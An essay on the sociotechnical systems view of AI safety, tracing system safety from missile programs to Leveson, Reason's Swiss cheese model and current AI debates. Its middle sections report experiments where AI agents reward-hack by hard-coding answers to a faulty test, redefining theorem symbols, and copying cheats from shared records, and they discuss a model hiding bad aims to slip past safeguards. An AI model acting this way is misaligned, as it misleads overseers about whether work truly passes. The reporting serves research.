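# The Sociotechnical Systems View of AI Safety: Non-linear Causality and Safety Culture

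## Accidents, systems and the route into AI safety

The sociotechnical systems view of AI safety is the position that accidents involving artificial intelligence arise from the way models, tools, people, organizations and rules work together, so making each of them reliable does not make the whole safe. Its supporters take most of their ideas from safety science, a field that developed around missiles, aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. They usually contrast this view with the more familiar kind of AI safety work, in which researchers work on the model itself by training it to refuse dangerous requests, testing it on benchmarks, or adding a filter that screens its output. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes good benchmark results as necessary for responsible design but not sufficient to establish safety.

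### The basic terms

Suppose that the emergency department of a hospital adopts a triage model. The software reads each new patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes and produces an urgency score, and the department orders its queue by that score. (The hospital is invented, and so is everything that happens in it below.)

The model is one component of the department, along with the nurse, the screen that displays the score, the doctor on duty, the rule about how often someone rechecks waiting patients, and the contract under which the vendor updates the software. Together they form a sociotechnical system, meaning people, organizations, rules and technology that jointly produce an outcome, in this case whether patients see a doctor in time. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, divides such a system into technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. Kroll and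 colleagues also include incentives, cultural beliefs, and political and economic forces. They say their definition is deliberately broad, and it covers almost everything in the life of a hospital.

Anyone who uses the idea therefore has to draw a boundary somewhere. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics whose work most AI writers on this subject rely on, concedes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the choice of boundary is arbitrary, and advises designers to draw it around the conditions they have some control over. The vendor's engineers can change how the triage model treats a missing blood-pressure reading, but they cannot hire another night nurse. The hospital's managers can hire the nurse, and a regulator could require both changes. Because they control different conditions, each of them would find different problems behind the same death.

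An emergent property is a property of the whole that depends on how the parts interact and can't be found by examining the parts one by one. Leveson's standard example is a valve in a chemical plant. An engineer can determine the valve's reliability on a test bench, as the probability that it meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. But the "safety of the valve" has no meaning until one knows which plant it sits in and what flows through it. Similarly, the triage model's vendor can report how often the score agrees with a panel of doctors, but the danger of a wrong score depends on the department using it. A score that is wrongly low does little damage where a nurse rechecks everyone every twenty minutes. If another department has cut its rechecks because it bought the model, a patient could die because of the same score.

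Kroll and colleagues describe a related failure in a real healthcare model, which selected patients for extra care using their past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had explicitly worried about bias but missed this problem. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could do the same harm, because the harm arises from the relation between the prediction, how the health system uses it and an inequality that existed long before the software.

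An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss people want to avoid. Leveson counts deaths, damaged property, pollution and failed missions as losses, and leaves it to the system's stakeholders to decide which are unacceptable. A hospital, for example, might list a death in the waiting room and a leak of patient records.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident under some conditions. Leveson defines it more strictly as a state that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions, and she excludes any state the system must pass through to do its job. Two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are a hazard by her definition, but an aircraft in the air is not, since air traffic control cannot do its work by keeping aircraft on the ground. Likewise, the hazard in a waiting room is not the presence of sick people but a gravely ill patient with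 a low score and no recheck due. On a quiet night, a doctor calls that patient in after ten minutes and no harm results, which engineers would call an incident. On a crowded Saturday, the patient dies. The hospital cannot control how many people fall ill on a Saturday, but it can ensure that nobody with a low score waits unobserved. This is why safety engineers aim at hazards and not directly at accidents.

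### The origin of system safety

Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them. Leveson (2003) recounts in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that the official explanation was usually pilot error, but many flight engineers in industry did not believe it. They argued that manufacturers had to design safety into an aircraft, just as they designed in stability or performance. The term "system safety" may date from a paper that C. O. Miller, a pioneer of aviation safety, gave at a 1954 seminar.

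Accidents involving the intercontinental missiles of that decade could not be blamed on pilots, because the missiles had none. According to Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013), each designer, manager and engineer on the Atlas and Titan programs was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem. Nobody was specifically responsible for safety, and problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed until it was too late. Within eighteen months of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had exploded in their silos during tests.

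Leveson quotes an Air Force manual on how the military lost a missile silo. An elevator raised the fueled missile to the surface for firing, and the designers had planned its counterweights only for that trip. In a test, however, the crew had to lower the fueled missile again to drain it. On the first attempt, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, then let the missile drop. The explosion widened the silo from 40 feet to about 100. The flaw was in the designers' assumption about what the elevator was for, so testing the counterweights against their specification would not have exposed it.

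The other losses in the manual had more varied causes than the argument for system safety might suggest. Five people died when a single failure in a hydraulic system, a conventional component failure, caused a 120-ton door to fall. In another silo, the people in charge continued a test against the safety engineer's advice, although oxygen had built up to a dangerous concentration, and the resulting fire destroyed a missile. Schedule pressure contributed to some of the failed launches. In all these cases, no one had the task of examining the system as a whole. Correcting the deficiencies would have cost so much that the military retired the weapon and sped up its successor, the Minuteman.

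Until then, aviation had relied on a method called fly-fix-fly: build the aircraft, fly it, find out why it crashed, correct that cause and fly again. The book chapter *The History of System Safety* says this worked best with low, slow aircraft. The method could not prevent the first accident of a given kind, which was unacceptable with a nuclear warhead. The Air Force therefore published a specification for system safety in 1962, and Minuteman was the first weapon built under a formal system safety program. In 1969 a military standard, MIL-STD-882, made such programs mandatory for everything the Department of Defense bought. NASA also adopted system safety after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground in 1967. The social side of the sociotechnical view appeared soon after the engineering side. In 1968 Jerome Lederer, whom NASA hired to run its safety work, wrote that system safety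 included the motivation of designers, the attitudes of top management, the effect of the law on accident investigations and even public sentiment.

Commercial aviation and nuclear power did well without any of this. They kept to a more part-by-part approach, making each component highly reliable, adding backups in case one fails, and learning from every accident. Leveson grants that learning from accidents has served both industries very well, because their basic designs change slowly enough for old lessons to still apply. AI developers are more like the missile builders in this respect, since they change their designs quickly and keep adding new uses. But testing a chatbot costs far less than testing a missile, and a company can patch a deployed model within days, which makes fly-fix-fly a reasonable policy as long as the first accident is tolerable.

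### Later theories of accidents

From the 1970s, sociologists studied how organizations contribute to accidents. Barry Turner argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters incubate, often for years, while warning signs accumulate and nobody connects them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will occasionally produce accidents whatever their operators do, because their parts interact in complex ways and disturbances spread before anyone can intervene. Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger traced the loss to NASA's gradual acceptance of departures from its own safety norms. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described in 1997 how pressure to save money and effort pushes organizations toward the edge of safe operation. Leveson combined the two traditions in a 2004 article and her 2011 book by treating an accident as a loss of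 control over the whole system, from regulators to physical components such as valves.

### Two routes into AI safety

In machine learning, "accident" at first had a narrower meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for cases in which a system designed for a particular task produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper set out five technical research problems, sorted by where in the design process things had gone wrong. A triage model that had learned the wrong objective would fit this scheme easily, but the department that cut its rechecks would not.

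People who study the present harms of AI noticed the gap first. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper that other researchers were already citing as a 2020 work, compared three of the five problems with real cases, including fatal crashes of an Uber test car and a Tesla. Their medical case was an oncology adviser that M. D. Anderson, a cancer center in Houston, built on IBM's Watson at a cost of $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they gave the system official guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general for the clinic, and the program closed before doctors trusted it with actual patients. Part of this problem fits the 2016 term "scalable oversight", which covers situations where checking a system's results takes too many resources to do often. But a better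 training objective would not have given the developers access to the records. These three cases, which Raji and Dobbe chose themselves, can show that the 2016 vocabulary leaves something out, but not how often the missing factors decide the outcome.

Others extended the argument over the next three years. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Dobbe co-wrote, traced harm to a "sociotechnical gap" between what society needs from a system and what engineers know how to build. Dobbe's 2022 chapter then applied each of Leveson's lessons to AI. One of its examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk-classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. According to Dobbe, the missing safeguards included legal ones, such as a proper way for families to contest the accusations.

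Lazar and Nelson (2023) brought the argument to *Science* in *AI safety on whose terms?*, objecting that governments were setting research priorities around a technical agenda that could not answer the critical questions. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current products. This group wanted the systems view to provide a way to explain injuries that had already happened, establish who should be held responsible, and give those affected a say in what counts as safe.

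Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk, up to and including human extinction, came to the same literature around 2022 for a different reason. Nobody can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that allows no second try. These researchers instead looked for influences that had made a difference across many hazardous technologies, especially safety culture, and assumed that the same influences would matter for AI. They also used the theory to argue that a young research field should spread its people and money over several lines of work, including some that affect safety indirectly. Hendrycks (2024) turned the approach into a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, which presents AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, recommends Leveson and Perrow, and gives special attention to very unlikely, very damaging events. Another chapter treats both AI systems and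 the societies around them as complex systems, in which well-meant interventions often have unintended side effects.

The two groups have met but not merged. A workshop at Stanford in November 2023 brought them together. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report a talk there by Shalaleh Rismani on applying Leveson's method of hazard analysis to machine learning. Two limits came up in the discussion. The method assumes that people already know which losses they care about, and Rismani thought that a security framework usually suits deliberate harm better. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, acknowledged past conflict between the groups and found considerable overlap in their hopes.

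Official documents have taken up the idea only in part. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts in early 2025, recommends system safety in its section on managing risk. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) points out that the executive summary omits this recommendation and that most of the remedies are technical. The dispute also continues. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from hypothetical future systems, and cite earlier work by Hendrycks as an example of treating AI as too novel for traditional safety concepts, although the 2024 textbook draws on the same tradition as they do.

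A hospital manager persuaded by all this would still have questions before changing anything in the emergency department. Is safety really a property of the whole department, when someone has to decide whether to buy this particular model? If a cut in rechecks in March and a dozen other things contribute to a death in November, what kind of cause is the cut? Since so many of these writers conclude that culture matters, can a hospital or an AI developer build a safety culture on purpose, and can anyone measure whether it has one?

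## The claim that safety belongs to the whole system

The argument for the systems view has four steps, though its supporters rarely set them out in a row:

1. How much harm a model does depends on how people use it and what they connect it to.
2. The properties of the components, examined one at a time, do not fix the behavior of the whole.
3. So nobody can establish that a system is safe by testing its components.
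4. Social factors, such as staffing, incentives and rules, are among the causes of accidents, and people can change them.

If this argument holds, a developer who works only on the model neglects some causes of harm and cannot know that the result is safe. Step 3 follows from the first two, so an objector has to dispute one of those or show that "establish" is too high a standard for any test to meet.

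### Does harm depend on use?

A well-known defense of the first step uses the example of phishing, in which a fraudulent email gets its reader to open a harmful link or attachment. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the email may be an ordinary message that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which a model that only writes the email has no access to. A developer could stop such a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defenses where the attack arrives, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

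Dobbe makes a similar point about accuracy. A face-recognition system used by people who want to persecute a minority does more harm as it gets more accurate. Weather models in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse such requests. The essay at first listed intimate images of adults made without consent as another exception, but they withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. They still consider blocking all nudes a worthwhile tradeoff for a developer, though they would not say the same of blocking all emails. So the model can be the best place for a fix even when the harm depends entirely on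 context. In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe similarly argued that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way do not help.

The phishing example is also a little dated because it assumes a model that only writes text. An agent that picks the victim, writes the email and builds the web page has most of the context and could reasonably refuse, though an attacker could still split the work among several agents so that none of them has the full context. The essay is mainly about misuse, and its authors think their argument applies less strongly to accidents.

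### Do the parts fix the whole?

When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. According to Kroll and colleagues, the MAX-8 version had key differences that pilots never learned of, and a series of fatal accidents followed. One could object that a subsystem with key differences is a different part. Real accidents are hard to use as evidence for the second step because a component seldom stays the same while its surroundings change.

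Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent was one session in which a model submitted work. Every agent received a programming problem and a file of tests. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not finish the task under these rules was supposed to stop and explain why. It could instead cheat, for example by writing code that returned whatever answer the faulty test expected. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

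When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put the same OpenAI model into teams of 4 and 16, whose members could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, including the wrong one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent where the record held only honest work.

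Those cheats arose within the teams, so some problems may have made every team member likely to cheat. To separate that effect from the influence of earlier accepted cheats, Vaid also planted records that differed only in how many accepted cheats they contained. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in one OpenAI model and from 17 to 58 percent in another.

In a further experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, against 2 percent for the rest. This comparison is less controlled than the one with planted records, because Vaid controlled only the first cheater. The cheating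 did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The result that best fits the systems view involves a safeguard that worked almost perfectly on its own but didn't stop cheating methods from reaching other agents. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there went on to cheat.

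### What testing agents singly leaves out

A developer who tested the first of these models one agent at a time would have recorded a cheating rate of 7 percent and missed that it could reach 94 percent. Vaid concludes that evaluators should let agents see the graded work of other agents. But a third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to an extra sentence in the teams' instructions, stating that a program would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when it was left out. A developer could therefore have found much of the problem by testing single agents with varied instructions, rather than assuming that the result from one narrow setting carried over to others.

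Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception to the pattern, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The choice of component did determine the outcome, at least in this setting, and any strong reading of the second step has to account for this result. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another research team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

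All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted. A first cheat can also arise by itself. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of theorem-proving agents. One agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

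This evidence makes the third step plausible, but it needs careful wording. A component test can show that something is dangerous, and it can support a claim of safety in the conditions the tester tried. Kroll and colleagues concede that no method does much better, because people can falsify a claim of safety but never prove it absolutely. They also concede that an organization may mistake a completed system-level analysis for a safe system. The advantage of studying the whole system is that it leaves out fewer of the relevant conditions.

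Dobbe draws a more radical conclusion and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The argument is that if safety requirements come from a context of use, nobody can write them for a model meant for every use, so organizations with safety-critical work may do better with simpler, narrower models. This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because a hospital can assess a general model in its own emergency department. It still can't rely on the developer's assurance that the model is safe in general.

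### The social causes

Vaid's systems contained no people, so the fourth step needs other evidence. Its supporters mostly draw on past accidents. Dobbe lists seven lessons from Leveson:

1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
2. A chain of events cannot adequately describe an accident, which involves the entire sociotechnical system.
3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. A training objective folds many dangerous situations into one number without naming any of them.
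4. An operator's error is a product of the working environment, so the way to reduce errors is to change that environment.
5. Highly reliable software can still be unsafe, because serious accidents usually come from wrong requirements and seldom from coding errors.
6. Systems tend to drift toward higher risk, and people can predict the drift and catch it.
7. Blame is the enemy of safety. Investigators should ask how the whole system contributed to a loss.

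Kroll and colleagues offer six "unlearned lessons", five of which concern how organizations behave. The table lists each lesson with earlier cases and how they think it appears among AI developers.

| Lesson | Earlier cases | Form in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies reward releases, and safety reviewers have no veto |
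| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Test versions go out quickly and become infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Managers sideline research on harms or route it through lawyers |
| Safe components do not make safe systems | Chernobyl, many cybersecurity incidents | Developers leave safety to filters and guard models |
| Kicking the can | Air France 447, the Uber test-car crash | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

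These cases show that such factors can contribute to disasters, but not how much, because the table includes only disasters in which earlier research had already found the relevant factor. It omits organizations that rushed or hid bad news but had no accident.

Kroll and colleagues illustrate poor risk perception with a health-care model that took past costs as a measure of illness, an example detailed enough to follow through the whole system. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), the original study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The model used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for a program of extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone above the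 55th.

The model was close to fair when judged by cost, which its developer had set it to predict, but not when judged by illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

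The hospital also had a human safeguard, because doctors helped decide who joined the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, so the doctors corrected very little. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, using a model retrained to predict them, would have given 29.2 percent. The trade outlet HealthExec reports that retraining on a combination of health and cost removed 84 percent of the bias.

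This case only partly supports the fourth step. The causes were largely social: unequal access to care and an industry habit of predicting costs. But the change that worked best was technical, and leaving the matter to professional judgment achieved almost nothing. The case also clarifies the third step. Comparing the scores with patients' actual health is still a test of the model, and anyone with the data could have run it, but they had to ask what the hospital was using the score for to know that they should. Dobbe describes the same order of work when he says that safety requirements start at the level of the system and that designers then translate them into requirements on the model.

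Kroll and colleagues cite site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, as a case where companies did manage to change a social factor. The company decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate, called the error budget, and accepts delays to new features when a service exceeds it. Executives can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a review afterwards. Outages cost a company money, so preventing them serves both safety and profit. Where safety doesn't serve profit, Kroll and colleagues expect that the pressure will have to come from outside the company, for instance from regulators.

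### Models with bad aims

Safety engineers developed most of these ideas for parts such as valves, which can fail but do not resist control. Suppose that a very capable model has aims its developers would reject, and conceals them. A careful company would assign more reviewers and set tighter permissions than a careless one, but the model could still look for gaps in these safeguards or behave well until someone relaxed them. Such a model would be dangerous in almost any organization, which would make technical work on alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend) necessary however careful the organization is.

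In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish two kinds of safety work. "Upstream" safety deals with matters such as a model's ability to evade human control, which researchers study before anyone has a particular use in mind. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car in the road and weather conditions it will meet.

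Defenders of the systems view do not deny that good components are necessary. They can add that organizations make the models, so a model's bad aim may result from a rushed training run or a manager who ignored a warning. That is fair, but the objection remains, because even an unhurried and honest company needs a training method that works, which good management alone does not supply.

A better reply is that alignment would not be enough either. A model can write a phishing email without having a bad aim. The agents that copied their teammates' cheats were standard released models that had been explicitly told not to cheat. The two kinds of cause may also reinforce each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) discusses a case in which OpenAI agents picked up exploits from one another through a message board. The foundation thinks the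 agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. What they read there may then have helped them justify what they were already doing.

The objection does defeat the slogan that safety is never a property of the model. Dobbe may well be right that AI models "cannot be safe in isolation", because calling a model safe requires some knowledge of where it will be used. But a model could still be unsafe in isolation, since one with enough capability and bad enough aims could be dangerous nearly everywhere.

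### Drawing the line, and seat belts

Dobbe follows Leveson's advice to draw the system's boundary around what the designer can influence. Without a boundary, staffing, contracts, culture and the economy would all count, and the systems view might guide no decision at all. Dobbe's example is software that predicts where crimes will occur. If the hazard is discriminatory policing, the designer can leave out a great deal but has to consider the police practices behind the arrest data. Removing bias from the model's output won't stop officers from over-policing certain neighborhoods, and their arrests become data for the next version.

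This rules out some options but doesn't rank the rest. Kroll and colleagues admit that few, if any, risk management methods in computing are known to find system-level problems. They also leave open whether Leveson's methods will carry over to AI, where developers specify much of the behavior through examples. The objection holds on this point, because neither they nor Dobbe offer a way to compare the value of another night nurse with that of a retrained triage model, and a hospital that can afford only one has to make that comparison.

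Seat belts raise another doubt, because they protect a reckless driver in a car made by an indifferent manufacturer without anyone's culture having to improve first. Kroll and colleagues, who adapted their title from Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, agree that belts work well. They add that the car industry had long defined safety as better roads, better-taught drivers and stricter enforcement, which left out the car itself. Belts address what Nader called attention to as the "second collision", in which the occupants hit the inside of the vehicle. Kroll and colleagues also mention that people who feel protected may drive less carefully, though they don't say how large this effect is.

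The history explains how belts became standard equipment, but a belt already in the car works regardless of that history. A developer with a proven technical fix therefore has no reason to hold it back until the organization improves. The retrained health-care model is one such fix. Vaid has also suggested, but not yet tried, a fix in which a system labels code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

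### A dispute among people who accept the argument

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" because they think that harm arises from interactions among the components of specific, real systems, and that talk of future catastrophe distracts from those systems. They also see a struggle over authority, in which framing safety as a technical puzzle about powerful models lets a small, unrepresentative group of technical experts make the final decisions.

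Hendrycks reached the opposite conclusion from much of the same literature. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika, calls safety an emergent property of a complex sociotechnical system, as Kroll and colleagues do, and applies the idea to threats to human survival. It argues against requiring every piece of research to reduce risk directly. A better anomaly detector, for instance, can reduce false alarms, making operators less likely to start ignoring real ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, cites nuclear reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control as hazardous operations that some organizations run without catastrophe, partly because they attend to their own procedures and structure.

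The four steps cannot settle this because they do not determine which losses matter most. The history of the field gives Hendrycks some support, since engineers created system safety for missiles because waiting for the first accident was too dangerous. But those engineers had a design to study. They could ask what would happen if a crew lowered a fueled missile back into its silo, whereas someone analyzing a future AI system does not yet know its components, its operators or what they will connect it to. The objection from Kroll and colleagues is strongest for future systems, because an analyst without a definite system to study tends to focus on the model, the one part that is easy to imagine. The objection is much weaker for the agents that companies already run, because an analyst can examine their logs, their permissions and the people in charge of them, with either an everyday injury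 or a catastrophe in mind.

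## Linear and non-linear causes

One lesson Dobbe takes from Leveson is that a chain of events cannot adequately describe an accident. Other writers on AI safety express this by calling the causes of accidents "non-linear". But people use the term to mean several different things, and some of the methods they call linear can handle more than they acknowledge.

A linear causal model explains an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. An investigator using this model traces the chain back from the injury to a root cause. *Linear and Latent Failure Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, describes the root cause as the trigger at the start of the chain.

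### Dominoes and whys

H. W. Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers insurance company, published the best-known causal chain in 1931. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he had reviewed 75,000 cases of injury and illness, most of them from plant managers. Heinrich pictured five dominoes in a row: the worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. He advised engineers to concentrate on the third domino and its immediate causes.

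In a row of dominoes, each fall is enough to cause the next. Heinrich knew that workplaces are not like this. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, quotes him admitting that a person with faults may never act unsafely, and that someone who falls may not be hurt. The domino model suits a short, fast sequence in which nothing has time to intervene, such as when a missile broke loose on its elevator and exploded in the silo.

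Heinrich's rule for ending an investigation influenced safety work more than his dominoes did. He told investigators to stop at the "first proximate and most easily prevented cause", and on this basis he attributed 88 percent of industrial accidents to unsafe acts, 10 percent to unsafe conditions and 2 percent to unpreventable causes. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) reports that attempts to find the research behind these figures have failed. It also cites a study of 91,773 injuries in Pennsylvania in 1953, which attributed 92 percent of the nonfatal injuries to hazardous conditions and 93 percent to unsafe acts, so at least 85 percent must have been attributed to both.

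Many investigators now use the five whys, a method of repeatedly asking why until they find causes beyond the worker's actions. Manuele describes a worker who died in an enclosed area full of a colorless, odorless toxic gas. The rules required a gas test before entry, but supervisors let people skip it. There was no alarm because the detection system had been deteriorating for years. Managers had rejected an auditor's advice to replace it and had then cut the maintenance staff by a third.

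An investigator who asks only about the worker will recommend stricter supervision, and one who asks only about the alarm will recommend a new alarm. Manuele would begin with the managers' tolerance of risk, and counts the worker's violation as a contributing factor but not the main one.

Root-cause analysis works well when the same part keeps failing in a design that seldom changes, because investigators can replace the part and see whether the failures stop. It works badly when investigators stop too soon. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia complained that many investigations find a technical flaw, connect it to an operator's error and go no further. The organization then repairs the part, retrains or replaces the person, and believes it has solved the problem.

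### Fault trees

Engineers often draw a fault tree to find the possible causes of an accident before it happens. They write the unwanted outcome at the top and work backward through everything that could produce it. In Hendrycks's examples, the engineer joins mechanical and electrical faults with an "or" because either can stop a pump, and joins fuel, oxygen and heat with an "and" because a fire needs all three.

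When a fault tree contains an "and", no single branch is enough to cause the fire, so the tree is not a chain. Fault trees can therefore represent a combination of causes, although critics often list them among linear models.

To estimate how likely the outcome is, the engineer multiplies probabilities wherever there is an "and". If each of two valves sticks on one day in a hundred, both stick on one day in ten thousand. This is correct only if the valves stick independently. Independence is a reasonable assumption for well-understood hardware with a long record of failures, where fault trees work best. Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations often multiply low probabilities that someone has merely asserted, then ignore the risk because the product is so small. The figures may come from a component's manufacturer and apply only with proper maintenance, which the organization may not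 be doing.

A fault tree also contains only the causes that somebody thought of. An ordinary fault tree has no loops, so it cannot represent an effect that influences its own cause.

### Swiss cheese

The Swiss cheese model, the most popular model of accidents, began as a drawing on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. The psychologist James Reason was trying to explain how human errors lead to disasters. John Wreathall, an engineer with a background in nuclear power, drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason added holes. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model, gives this account as Reason recalled it to Larouzee. A colleague suggested the comparison with cheese, which became famous through a short article for doctors.

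Each slice is a safeguard and each hole is a weakness in it. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) explains that a hole in one slice usually does no harm, and that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes are active failures, meaning unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Others are latent conditions, such as poor design or gaps in supervision, which can go unnoticed for years. In the invented hospital with the triage model, a nurse's failure to do a recheck on Saturday night because she forgot is an active failure, while the managers' decision in March to schedule fewer rechecks is a latent condition.

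Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, sorted accident models into simple linear models like the dominoes, "complex linear" models in which latent conditions and unsafe acts add up, and systemic models in which causes and effects influence each other. He put the Swiss cheese model in the second group. Leveson was more critical and called it another version of the domino model, with cheese in place of the dominoes.

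Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, thinks Leveson has this backward, and he is right on this point. A falling domino knocks over the next one, but when a safeguard fails, the next one normally holds, which is why people use several. A falling domino is a sufficient cause, meaning that it brings about the outcome if nothing else changes. A failed safeguard is a necessary or "but-for" cause, meaning that the accident would not have happened without it.

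The critics' objection about chance is stronger. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes the usual reading, in which the holes open and close at random and line up by luck. On this reading, a fourth slice should help about as much as the third did. Hopkins acknowledges that real safeguards are often not independent, and that the failure of one sometimes makes the rest fail, but he doesn't consider this a flaw in the model. Even if he is right, people use the model to reason about numbers. Hendrycks suggests that in many cases it is reasonable to assume that each new layer of defense removes 90 percent of the remaining risk. He applies this to three layers for an AI system: training it to refuse harmful requests, giving it an artificial conscience and monitoring it once deployed. Whether the third layer catches 90 percent of the cases that the first two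 miss depends on why they were missed.

The Swiss cheese model helps people look beyond the last person who made a mistake and persuades them that one safeguard is not enough. It may be less good at giving them a common understanding. Perneger showed the unlabeled picture to health professionals who said they were comfortable with it. Only about half knew that the arrow through the holes led to an accident, and just 30 percent identified an active error as one of the holes.

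### Causes that combine

"Non-linear causality" covers causes that work in combination, effects out of proportion to their causes, and effects that feed back on their causes. People also use the term for safeguards that fail together. These call for different repairs, so it helps to examine them separately. The numbers in the next three examples are invented.

Suppose the hospital's managers are worried about production pressure and about weak monitoring of waiting patients. Production pressure is pressure to work faster or more cheaply, and here it comes from a target for moving patients through the department. The table gives the yearly risk of a preventable death in the waiting room.

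| | Good monitoring | Weak monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| No production pressure | 0% | 1% |
| Production pressure | 1% | 10% |

A hospital with both production pressure and weak monitoring has a risk of 10 percent. If the managers either drop the production target or improve the monitoring, that change alone reduces the risk by 9 points, to 1 percent. One could therefore truthfully attribute nine tenths of the risk to production pressure, or nine tenths to weak monitoring. The two reductions add up to 18 points, which is more than the hospital's total risk.

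This is because most of the risk arises only when both problems are present. Each problem alone adds 1 point of risk to an otherwise safe hospital, but both together add 10. Whichever problem the managers fix first, the first repair removes 9 points and the second removes 1, so they should normally start with the cheaper repair. Each problem could be assigned 5 points, the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second, but no single repair removes 5 points.

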